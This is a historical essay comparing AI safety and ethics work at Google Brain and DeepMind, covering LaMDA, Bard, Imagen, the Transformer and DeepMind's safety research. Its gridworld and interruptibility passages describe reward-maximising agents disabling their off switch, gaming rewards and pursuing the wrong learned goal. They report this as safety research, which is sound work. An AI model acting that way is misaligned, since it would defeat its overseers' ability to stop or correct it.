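LaMDA was less purely a Brain project than Meena. The paper has some 60 authors and gives their affiliation only as Google. They include Marian Croak, who by then ran the company's responsible-AI teams. The acknowledgements include Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, who had moved to Google. He later called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", as Kelly reported for ITPro. Because Suleyman had some part in the project, LaMDA offers a less independent comparison with DeepMind.

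LaMDA's developers took safety much more seriously than they had with Meena. They turned Google's AI Principles into a list of things the model should never do, such as give medical or financial advice, repeat racial stereotypes, spread conspiracy theories or back a political candidate. Workers and volunteers then held 8,000 conversations with the model, some designed to get it to break a rule. Other workers checked about 48,000 replies against the list.

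From these judgements, LaMDA learned to predict whether a reply would break a rule. When someone sends a message, the model writes several possible answers, discards those it rates as too risky, and ranks the rest by

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each $P$ is its estimate of the probability that a human judge would describe the answer that way.

The team also trained LaMDA to check facts with a search tool, a calculator and a translator. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the first draft of LaMDA's reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. LaMDA searched for both names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with the fact that she had practised Japanese flower arranging.

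The table below shows how much of the improvement came from size and how much from the extra training. "Safe" is the share of replies to provocative messages that broke no rule, and "supported" is the share of replies with factual claims that judges could confirm from a known source.

| Model | Safe | Supported | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, no extra training | 84.8% | 45.0% | 76.6% |
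| 137 billion parameters, no extra training | 88.0% | 57.9% | 80.2% |
| 2 billion parameters, extra training | 93.8% | 53.0% | 81.8% |
| 137 billion parameters, extra training | 95.2% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

Making the model almost seventy times larger raised its safety score by about 3 points. Safety training raised the small model's score by 9 points, so the small model with this training scored higher than the large one without it. In the largest model, the training cut the share of unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%.

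That was real progress, but LaMDA still broke a rule in about one in 21 replies to provocative messages. Ordinary users would provoke it less often, but Google Assistant, where the developers hoped to put it, had more than 500 million users a month. More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies lacked support. In one conversation, it correctly said that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but then said he had brought back moon rocks.

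The safety score also missed some kinds of harm. When a tester wrote that they felt depressed, the model without safety training suggested a walk, a friend and, if those failed, a psychiatrist, while the safety-trained version recommended stand-up comedy. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that some of LaMDA's answers were still problematic, that their testers mostly found common faults rather than rare ones, and that the score did not measure harms that develop slowly, such as users becoming dependent on the chatbot.

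### The departure of LaMDA's developers

De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not make it public. In May 2021, Pichai presented it at Google's annual conference with two prerecorded conversations in which it played Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

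When the two men prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later explained in an interview that they thought they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed the model was sentient. He said the company dropped the plan because his claim was causing controversy among staff. Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with LaMDA. His explanation makes him central to the decision, and no other named person has confirmed it. Later in 2022, Google let the public try LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, a set of narrow demonstrations that included one limited to talking about dogs. Google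 (2022) described the demonstrations as experiments.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. This makes Google's caution look more reasonable, especially because LaMDA's developers had named dependence as a danger they could not yet measure. But Character.AI sold role-play and companionship, so its troubles don't show what would have happened if Google had added LaMDA to Assistant in 2021.

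### Imagen

Brain's Toronto team made a similar decision about images. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presented Imagen, which makes a picture from a written description. A language model turns the description into numbers, a second network uses them to turn random noise into a tiny image, and two more networks enlarge it. Judges preferred its images to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

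The team released neither the code nor a public demonstration, and gave several reasons:

- **Misuse:** People could use an image generator for harassment or misinformation.
- **Training data:** Imagen learned partly from a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. An audit of that collection had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The team had filtered only part of its data.
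- **Bias:** In small internal tests, Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match men and women to jobs according to Western stereotypes.
- **Quality:** Its pictures of people were less convincing. Judges who saw an Imagen picture and a real photograph chose Imagen's as more realistic 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when neither showed people.

Saharia and colleagues cited "Stochastic Parrots" as a source on the biases of language models, about eighteen months after Google had refused to put its name on the paper.

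Imagen is better evidence of restraint at Brain than either chatbot, because its researchers defended the decision to withhold their own work. They called it "our decision" and strongly warned others against using such models in products without great care. But in the acknowledgements they thanked Croak and a company spokesman for advice, so they may not have made the decision alone.

### Why did Google hold back?

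Safety and fairness were the company's official reasons, and they have some independent support. Nemade gave the same explanation for Meena, and current and former employees told reporters that Google had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of putting it into search. The novelist Robin Sloan, who had tried one of Google's experimental writing tools, told the Associated Press that he believed the company was "being thoughtful and cautious" (Fortune, 2023), though he was judging from outside. The test results are stronger evidence, because LaMDA had the faults Google claimed to be worried about.

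Others put more weight on Google's concern for its reputation. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler, and some of Google's staff feared a repeat. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that disputes over bias and over Lemoine's claims had made executives afraid that a public demonstration could damage the company's image. This motive is hard to separate from safety, since a chatbot that insults people harms both them and Google. The difference matters most for dangers that would not embarrass the company, because a firm worried only about its image might ignore them.

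The same employees mentioned the risk to search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on links, including paid ones. It could also take visitors away from news sites and other publishers whose pages Google depends on.

Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified at the company's antitrust trial that it had been keeping the technology "behind the covers" while gradually developing it. According to Fortune (2023), the Justice Department argued that Google stopped hesitating once Microsoft's plans to put ChatGPT into Bing became public. The government's lawyers had an interest in showing that Google was slow when it had no serious competitor. Their argument is some evidence that Google had little to gain by hurrying, but nobody has produced an order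 blocking LaMDA to protect advertising.

Slow approvals probably made the delays worse. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers struggled to get access to Google's most advanced models, and often tried out ideas on other companies' models before trying to get through Google's bureaucracy. This could explain a delay of months, but Pichai knew about LaMDA and personally tried to keep its developers, so he could have sped up its release if he had wanted to.

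### Bard

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and told staff to add similar technology to the company's main products. Google announced a chatbot called Bard, based partly on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would have led to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that read, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch."

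Jen Gennai led the group responsible for applying the AI Principles. In December she told the group that a fairness score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, although products still had to score 100% on child safety. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, she overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

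Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment with extra safeguards and warnings. Her account makes the process sound more orderly but confirms that Google launched Bard after its own reviewers had warned against it. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

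The launch weakens the safety explanation for Google's earlier caution. Chatbots still invented facts, but after ChatGPT, not having one threatened Google's reputation and search business more than releasing one did. People who cared about safety could also have changed their minds, since keeping Bard private would prevent less harm once the public could use ChatGPT. But that argument doesn't justify overriding reviewers who thought Bard itself was unready. Most likely, many people at Google had real concerns about safety, and its leaders acted on them as long as doing so did little harm to the business.

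### The Transformer

Google was cautious about products, but for years it published the ideas behind them for anyone to use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most important one, the Transformer. Three of the paper's eight authors listed Google Brain as their affiliation, and three listed Google Research.

Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this made it hard to divide the work among many processors, so training time grew with the length of the text. A Transformer compares every word with every other word, and can make those comparisons at the same time. For a passage of 1,000 words, an older network needs 1,000 steps in sequence, while a Transformer makes about a million comparisons in parallel. This takes more arithmetic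 but suits modern chips, which can do huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer mainly on translation. From English to German, it beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, after much less training. Its speed also made it practical to train far larger models, including those behind ChatGPT.

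Brain's researchers had little reason to foresee this in 2017, when the paper looked like an advance in translation, so publishing it wasn't reckless. But after the potential was clear, they continued to publish much of what a competitor needed to build a similar model, even though Google kept the finished models to itself. Adiwardana and colleagues reported that the better a model predicted text, the higher people rated its conversation, which showed other labs how to improve their own chatbots. Thoppilan and colleagues called their paper "a recipe for generating 'LaMDAs'".

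According to MarketBeat (2023), Zoubin Ghahramani, one of Google's research leaders, said in November 2022 that the excitement over OpenAI's image generator was "a little bit annoying" because Google had developed much of the technology. He also said he was proud that Google published research others could build on.

To someone who shares Legg's fears, this openness may matter more than the unreleased chatbots. A rude or biased Meena would have hurt some of its users, but the Transformer helped every lab, including the least careful, build more powerful AI sooner. Google's stated reasons for restraint concerned bias, false information and offensive replies, not the risk that AI might escape human control.

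### Comparison with DeepMind

DeepMind also had a chatbot that it did not release, Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes the system, which looked up evidence with Google Search. On its own, the decision not to release Sparrow is weak evidence that DeepMind's founding mission influenced it, because Google was keeping LaMDA from general use in the same year and both labs were subject to the same AI Principles and chief executive.

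The employees who described the refusals attributed them to Google's principles, its image and its search business, not to pressure from DeepMind, though Google might still have been less cautious if it had never owned DeepMind.

The researchers' attitudes are better evidence of whether the mission had an effect. Meena's and LaMDA's developers pushed for release, and the two most prominent left when they could not get it. If Sparrow's developers argued for keeping it private because they thought it dangerous, the labs' chatbot teams did differ. But Imagen's developers at Brain also defended withholding their model on ethical grounds, so the difference would be stronger evidence of the mission's effect if Sparrow's developers were worried specifically about the dangers of advanced AI.

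## What did DeepMind do in the same years?

DeepMind had a technical safety team by mid-2017 and kept one until the merger, whereas Brain apparently never had one. The labs' ethics records are more similar. DeepMind created more oversight bodies than Brain, but one worked in secret and another closed after less than three years. None prevented DeepMind's worst known failure, a hospital project that used the records of 1.6 million patients without properly telling them.

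### The technical safety team

DeepMind made an announcement in June 2016 about AI that people can safely interrupt, and later that year it hired several specialists, including Jan Leike and Viktoriya Krakovna. In July 2017 Amodei named DeepMind as one of two labs with a safety team, and DeepMind (2017) described the team as "established" in a review of that year.

Shane Legg, the founder who had warned about AI in 2011, co-wrote many of the team's papers. This is the most direct link between the founding safety mission and DeepMind's research. The main papers were:

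- *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016): how to stop a learning program without teaching it to avoid being stopped.
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017): the joint project with OpenAI, in which a program learned from people's choices between short clips.
- *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017): eight small tests of unsafe behaviour.
- *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018): a way to measure the damage a program does while it pursues its task.
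- *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018): a plan for supervising programs on tasks too complicated for one person to judge.
- *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022): evidence that a program can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right behaviour.

The first of these, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, uses the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Suppose (with invented numbers) that fetching earns 10 points and sorting earns 6, and that a person interrupts half the trips outside. A robot that averages its results will value fetching at 5 points and stay indoors to sort boxes.

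Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Many programs keep an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In a method called Sarsa, the program adjusts that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation, $a'$ the action the program takes there, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. If a person forces the robot to stop, $a'$ is the forced action, and its low value drags the estimate down. Q-learning, an older method, uses

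$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is based on the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it. Interruptions therefore don't make fetching look worse. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa so as well.

Their proof deals with a bias in learning, but a program might still work out that an off switch threatens its reward and interfere with it. DeepMind tested this possibility the following year.

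### AI Safety Gridworlds

For *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Legg, Krakovna and five colleagues built a set of grid worlds, each at most 10 by 10 squares, in which a program moves up, down, left or right. In most of them, the program loses a point for each move and gains 50 points for reaching a goal, and each attempt lasts at most 100 moves.

The researchers kept two scores. The program learned from the first, its reward. The second, which they hid from the program, measured what they actually wanted. The two scores differ in the first four worlds below, as they do when a designer has specified a task badly. In the last four they agree, and the difficulty comes from the world itself.

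| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| Safe interruption | A square on the way to the goal freezes the program half the time. A button disables the square. |
| Side effects | A box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, and the program can't get it out again. |
| Absent supervisor | A short cut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. |
| Reward gaming | The program earns points for crossing arrows on a race track. |
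| Self-modification | A drink of whisky is worth 5 points but makes 90% of later moves random. |
| Distributional shift | After training, the researchers move a pool of lava. |
| Adversaries | A friend, an enemy or a neutral party decides which of two boxes holds the reward. |
| Safe exploration | The program has to find its way around an island without falling into the water. |

In the first world, a program that only maximises reward will learn to press the button that disables its off switch, even though nobody programmed it to avoid being switched off. Being frozen half the time lowers its score by at least 25 points on average, because it halves the chance of earning the 50 points at the goal. Each move to the button loses one point, and the detour is short on such a small grid.

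The race track shows how a sensible-looking reward can fail. It has eight squares, four of them with arrows. A program gains 3 points for entering an arrow square clockwise and loses 1 point for every move, so a lap earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points. But a program that keeps stepping back off an arrow square and onto it again earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point every two moves, or also 4 points in eight moves. It can therefore earn as much reward without racing, while the hidden score measures only progress around the track.

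Leike and colleagues tested two leading reinforcement learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. The programs tended to collect the visible reward at the expense of the hidden score. In the lava world, they learned a good route in training but did badly once the lava had moved. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, but Orseau and Armstrong's proof about Q-learning did not apply to the button, because it dealt with interruptions from outside the world the program was learning about, whereas the freezing square was part of that world.

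The tests judged programs on requirements they had not been given. This may seem unfair, but designers of real systems also forget to mention things. The team was looking for general habits that would help in unfamiliar worlds, such as preferring actions that can be undone. It warned that tuning a program to pass these eight tests would not be progress. Fortune (2017) reported that the tests would reveal whether algorithms strayed from safety as they improved themselves. This overstated the tests, since the programs were only learning to move around a grid.

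*Concrete Problems* also lists four of the eight problems (side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and distributional shift). DeepMind's best-known safety tests thus drew partly on a paper led by Brain researchers, and the two labs influenced each other.

### From tests to remedies

Krakovna and colleagues used similar grids to work on side effects. Like the better version of the penalty in *Concrete Problems*, theirs compared the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, but it penalised the robot only for making states harder to reach:

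$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is what the state would be if the robot had done nothing, and $S$ is the set of all possible states. $R(x; s)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the robot could get from $x$ to $s$.

Suppose a room has a vase that is whole or broken and a box that is on the left or the right, giving four possible states. If the robot moves the box, the penalty in the simplest version is zero because the robot can move it back. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which the vase is whole, so the penalty is $2/4 = 0.5$. This works without anyone telling the robot about vases. However, a real room has too many possible states to list, and the formula gives each lost state the same weight whether or not people care about it.

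The reward modelling paper addressed scalable oversight. A person who wants a program to write a novel can't read and rate thousands of drafts. Leike and colleagues suggested first training simpler assistants, for example one that summarises the plot and one that checks the grammar, and using their help to judge the drafts. Even simpler assistants could help train those. The plan depends on work being easier to judge than to do, and a mistake by a low-level assistant could spread to every system above it.

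In 2022, Rohin Shah and his colleagues showed that better supervision may not be enough. They studied a program that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program kept following it and lost points. It had learned to follow the leader, which had earned the same reward throughout training as visiting the spheres in the right order.

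### How much safety research did each lab do?

Neither lab's output is easy to count. In a 2024 review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024. Only about half of that period came before the merger, and it excludes the years when DeepMind's team was new. The figure also doesn't compare Brain with DeepMind.

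Any such comparison would depend on what counts as safety. Brain's total is large if adversarial examples count, but little remains besides *Concrete Problems* if only research aimed at systems much more capable than today's counts. A search would also tend to find more of DeepMind's work, because DeepMind had a named team that published under its own label, while Brain's researchers were spread across other subjects.

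The size of DeepMind's safety team is also hard to establish. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had eight authors, all at DeepMind, which gives a rough idea of the team's size in late 2017. But some of them may have belonged to other teams, and some members of the safety team may not have worked on the paper. By May 2022 DeepMind was recruiting for two groups, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. Geoffrey Irving, who led Scalable Alignment, had worked at Brain and then OpenAI, and became a safety researcher after leaving Brain. He returned to Google in 2019 by joining DeepMind, which already had a safety team.

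### The ethics board

The ethics board that Google promised in 2014 remains the most obscure part of DeepMind's record. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation in the magazine *1843* based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reported that the promise rested on a legal document called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the board would control any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. The magazine understood that all three founders were members of the board. Hassabis declined to be interviewed for the article.

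If this account is right, DeepMind's founders gained a power over their future work that no one at Brain is known to have sought. But that power concerned a technology that did not exist, and no decision by the board has become public, so an outsider can't tell whether it ever restrained anyone.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had also spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give it more independence, partly because its leaders thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google refused, and a board made up mostly of senior Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. In the two years before the merger, DeepMind's special terms therefore protected it less from its parent company than their wording had suggested in 2014.

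Google's attempt to involve outsiders also failed. It cancelled a planned external advisory council in April 2019 after protests about some of its members, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. The main bodies are now internal. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against the AI Principles, and an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, for extreme risks.

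### The Ethics & Society unit

DeepMind launched a research unit, Ethics & Society, on 3 October 2017. It was led by Verity Harding, who had worked on public policy for Google in Europe, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that all uses of AI should remain under "meaningful human control" and benefit society, and that the unit would study what this meant in practice and fund outside research.

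The unit had eight staff and hoped to triple that within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). At that size, it would have been about twice as large as Brain's Ethical AI team, which Mitchell was forming at almost the same time. Six outside fellows advised the unit. Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* reported that they were unpaid and had signed no non-disclosure agreements, and that the unit would publish all its research in full. The fellows were therefore in a good position to criticise DeepMind, although as advisers they couldn't order it to do anything.

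The fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about smarter-than-human AI, and the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs. DeepMind evidently wanted the same group of advisers to consider both long-term danger and present social harm, while Brain's Ethical AI team concentrated on present harm.

The unit may have been a reaction to bad press over the hospital scandal, as SiliconANGLE's headline suggests, or a planned extension of the founders' concerns. Telecompaper reported that it had been in preparation for 18 months, which means work began in about April 2016. *New Scientist* revealed the extent of DeepMind's access to patient data at the end of that month, so the dates are consistent with either explanation.

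### Streams and the Royal Free

DeepMind and the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), were developing Streams, a phone app that checks test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerts a doctor or nurse. To test it in late 2015 and 2016, the Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients.

In July 2017 Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled that the hospital trust had broken data protection law. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), patients would not have expected anyone to use their records this way, and the trust should have told them much more. The regulator could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but instead asked it to sign commitments that included finding a proper legal basis for the project and paying for an audit.

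The ruling was against the Royal Free, not DeepMind. Data protection law puts most of the responsibility on the controller, which decides how to use the data, and less on a processor, which follows instructions. DeepMind was a processor. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an independent review found that DeepMind had not broken the law.

In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the rules on patient data and had treated Streams as a tool for clinicians rather than something accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong," they wrote. They regretted that the first contract lacked detail and that DeepMind had not publicised the project. The company had since replaced the contract and begun publishing its agreements with other hospitals. They also pointed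 out that nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day.

Some of the corrective work took longer. DeepMind (2018) reported that an audit had recommended that it continue checking staff with remote access to the system and end an outdated agreement from January 2016 that was still in place.

A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim in December 2024. *All Class, No Action*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the claim failed because not every patient in the group had a realistic chance of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy. The ruling was about whether such a large group could sue together and did not change the regulator's criticisms.

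Streams did not yet rely on AI, and its problems were unrelated to losing control of a machine. DeepMind's founders had spent years thinking about an AI catastrophe, but that did not prepare them for an ordinary question about consent. Their concern with advanced AI is therefore poor evidence of how carefully the company would treat people's data.

### The health reviewers

DeepMind arranged for outsiders to review its health work. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had nine members, including Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament. The panel published two annual reports, covering topics such as data, security and whether DeepMind's app was useful to clinicians. The second report (2018) linked to the contracts with four hospital trusts.

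Accounts differ on why DeepMind created the panel. Research Professional News wrote that it was a response to concerns about patient data. Suleyman and King claimed that DeepMind had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". King (2018) dated the panel to the launch of the health division in February 2016 in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. That date puts the panel before the criticism, but "long before" is generous, because the *New Scientist* story came out about two months later.

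The panel's end was less impressive. On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would move to Google. According to a statement in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, the panel would close because it was "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity". The reviewers had been pressing DeepMind to explain how it planned to make money from health care. According to Engadget, some had also questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

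DeepMind promised in 2016 that nobody would link patient data to Google's products or accounts. When the project later moved to Google, critics regarded the move as a broken promise, though the company said that the hospitals would still control the data. The project's review panel could publish criticism, but its members couldn't keep it open once the project belonged to Google. No comparable panel is known to have reviewed Brain's work, so DeepMind did more than Brain in this respect while its panel lasted.

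### Two papers on the risks of language models

DeepMind provides an unusually close comparison for Google's treatment of "Stochastic Parrots." *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks, and all 23 authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation. People from AI ethics and technical safety wrote it together, including Legassick from Ethics & Society and safety researchers such as Irving.

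The 21 risks fall into six areas:

- **Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity**, such as a model that assumes a family always has a father, a mother and a child.
- **Information hazards**, such as leaking or correctly guessing private facts about a person.
- **Misinformation**, such as bad medical or legal advice.
- **Malicious uses**, including fraud, computer viruses and surveillance.
- **Human-computer interaction**, such as misplaced trust in a system that seems human.
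- **Automation, access and the environment**, including worse jobs and the energy that models use.

"Stochastic Parrots" had already covered much of this, including the risks of skewed web text, leaked personal data and misplaced trust in fluent prose. Weidinger and colleagues cited it several times.

DeepMind's "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" addressed a less awkward question than whether language models had become too big. It organised 21 risks so that developers could reduce them, but did not weigh the benefits of the models against the harms. A manager could agree with all 21 and still build larger models. The paper concentrated on the use of finished models and mentioned the environmental effects of training only briefly, although energy was one of the subjects on which Dean had attacked the Brain paper.

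DeepMind published "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" on 8 December 2021, together with a paper on Gopher, its own 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher was a research model that no customer used, and the risk paper made its launch look more responsible. Google's search engine, however, already used BERT when Gebru's managers ordered her to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots", so her paper could only make an existing Google product look worse.

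Weidinger and colleagues began their paper in autumn 2020, around the time that Gebru and Bender started theirs, but finished it in summer 2021, after Google had lost both ethics leads and much of its reputation among researchers in the field. Blocking a second paper on the same subject would have done Google serious further harm, so the DeepMind team may have benefited from the fight at Brain.

Less is public about the DeepMind paper's approval. Nobody has published a record of who at DeepMind or Google reviewed it, or of any changes they requested. A shorter version passed outside review in 2022 at FAccT, the conference that had accepted "Stochastic Parrots" the year before. DeepMind let its staff publish a long and candid list of harms under its name, but that doesn't show it would have accepted a paper questioning whether it should build Gopher at all.

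### Complaints and public silence

DeepMind has also been criticised for how it handled internal complaints. Fortune (2022) summarised a *Financial Times* investigation into the company's response to an employee's allegation of sexual harassment by a researcher. She said she had to stay out of his building for her safety but was forbidden to tell anyone about the complaint. Her manager, who didn't know, kept pressing her to attend meetings there. DeepMind disputed part of this and said it had told the man in September 2019 not to contact her. Two other former employees said the company put its brand and its top researchers' reputations first. Gebru and Mitchell made similar charges against Google.

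DeepMind was founded partly out of fear of AI, but in 2026 Vishal Maini, a former communications officer there, said that the company had barred public talk of extinction risk. If he is right, staff could not tell the public why the company had a safety team. Maini was well placed to know, because he co-wrote the 2018 reward modelling paper and, in the same year, he and Pedro Ortega wrote an introduction to the safety team's work for a general audience. The introduction divided the subject into specification, robustness and assurance, which are engineering terms.

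The account of the ban is one person's recollection, and the ban can't have been complete or permanent. DeepMind publicly named Bostrom as an adviser in 2017. In August 2022 Krakovna posted a summary of what members of the alignment team thought of a long list of arguments that AI would destroy humanity. In May 2023, a month after the merger was announced, Hassabis and Legg signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The ban may have applied mainly to official publicity in the late 2010s, with researchers freer to write for other specialists.

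Google DeepMind's recent public position is the opposite of the one Maini described. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, who also signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk. She was not replying to Maini, and she was talking about what the company should do now.

Former staff may have had legal reasons to keep quiet. In November 2026, Radar Digital (2026) reported that employees were protesting against contracts that banned them from criticising the company for life. Google answered that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees and had removed it for new employees, but the researchers wanted it removed from older contracts too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration in the London office. It is unclear how many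 people signed such contracts before the merger. If many did, the small number of public critics from DeepMind is weak evidence that its staff were content.

At least one other publicist, Dex Hunter-Torricke, has spoken out. He helped shape the lab's message after ChatGPT came out and left in late 2025 to campaign for restraints on the industry. He told TIME, "I only told half the story."

### The two records side by side

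| | Google Brain | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety team** | Probably none in July 2017; interested individuals chose their own topics | In place by July 2017; two groups by 2022 |
| **Main safety papers** | *Concrete Problems*; adversarial examples; interpretability work such as the saliency-map checks | Interruptible agents; human preferences (with OpenAI); Gridworlds; reward modelling |
| **Ethics bodies** | Ethical AI team, mainly for research; Google's company-wide reviews | Secret ethics board; Ethics & Society unit; health reviewers, 2016–2018; later, oversight by Google executives |
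| **Known failures** | Loss of both ethics leads and of trust among outside researchers | Use of Royal Free patients' records; disputed handling of a harassment complaint |
| **Treatment of critics** | Google ordered staff to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" or remove their names, then forced out Gebru and fired Mitchell | Published the paper on 21 risks; reportedly barred public talk of extinction risk |

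## What happened to the safety and ethics teams after the 2023 merger?

DeepMind's technical safety work continued inside the merged lab, which appears to have kept its AGI safety team through the latest reorganisation, in September 2026. Google moved its ethics and responsible AI staff several times. In August 2026 it decided to transfer about 90 of them from Google DeepMind to the division that handles Google's lobbying.

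Google Brain and DeepMind merged in April 2023, so they can't be compared as separate labs after that date. But later events give some idea of which lab's habits lasted, because the merger put staff from both under the same managers.

### Who ran the merged lab

DeepMind's people took most of the senior posts. Hassabis became chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since its early years, led research. Hassabis (2023) told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that Zoubin Ghahramani, one of Google's research leaders, would report to Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new board to oversee the lab's research, and Legg and four others would choose its members. Dean became Google's chief scientist and helped lead the project that became Gemini, but Fortune (2023) reported that he was leaving management.

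Google merged the two labs mostly to move faster. Hassabis wrote that building general AI safely and responsibly required the lab to work faster and make decisions more simply. His note announced a board for research progress but no new body for safety.

The merger also separated Brain's model builders from the people who had studied the harms of such models. Google had put its responsible-AI groups, including the former Ethical AI team, under Marian Croak in February 2021 (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). In 2023 Pichai and Hassabis left responsible AI in Google Research, which now reported to James Manyika, the head of Google's Technology & Society teams. Google DeepMind therefore got most of Brain, but the researchers whom Gebru and Mitchell had hired did not move there as a group. DeepMind's own safety and ethics researchers came with the rest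 of their lab.

### The 2024 reorganisations

In early 2024 Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai had founded in 2018 to check projects against the AI Principles. The team served the whole company, so the breakup is evidence about Google more than about either lab. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the team had reviewed more than 500 projects in the previous year, including Bard. Gennai left suddenly, and 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, part of the global affairs division. Google said the work would continue but gave few details.

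It is hard to say how much protection Google lost when the reviewers moved to global affairs. Most product teams had never been required to consult them, and Gennai had reportedly overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. The move's larger significance was that the reviewers now belonged to a department that also handles the company's relations with governments.

In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google Research's responsible-AI teams would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". All the Google Research teams that built large models moved there too. Pichai also promised standard requirements for launching AI features and more "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

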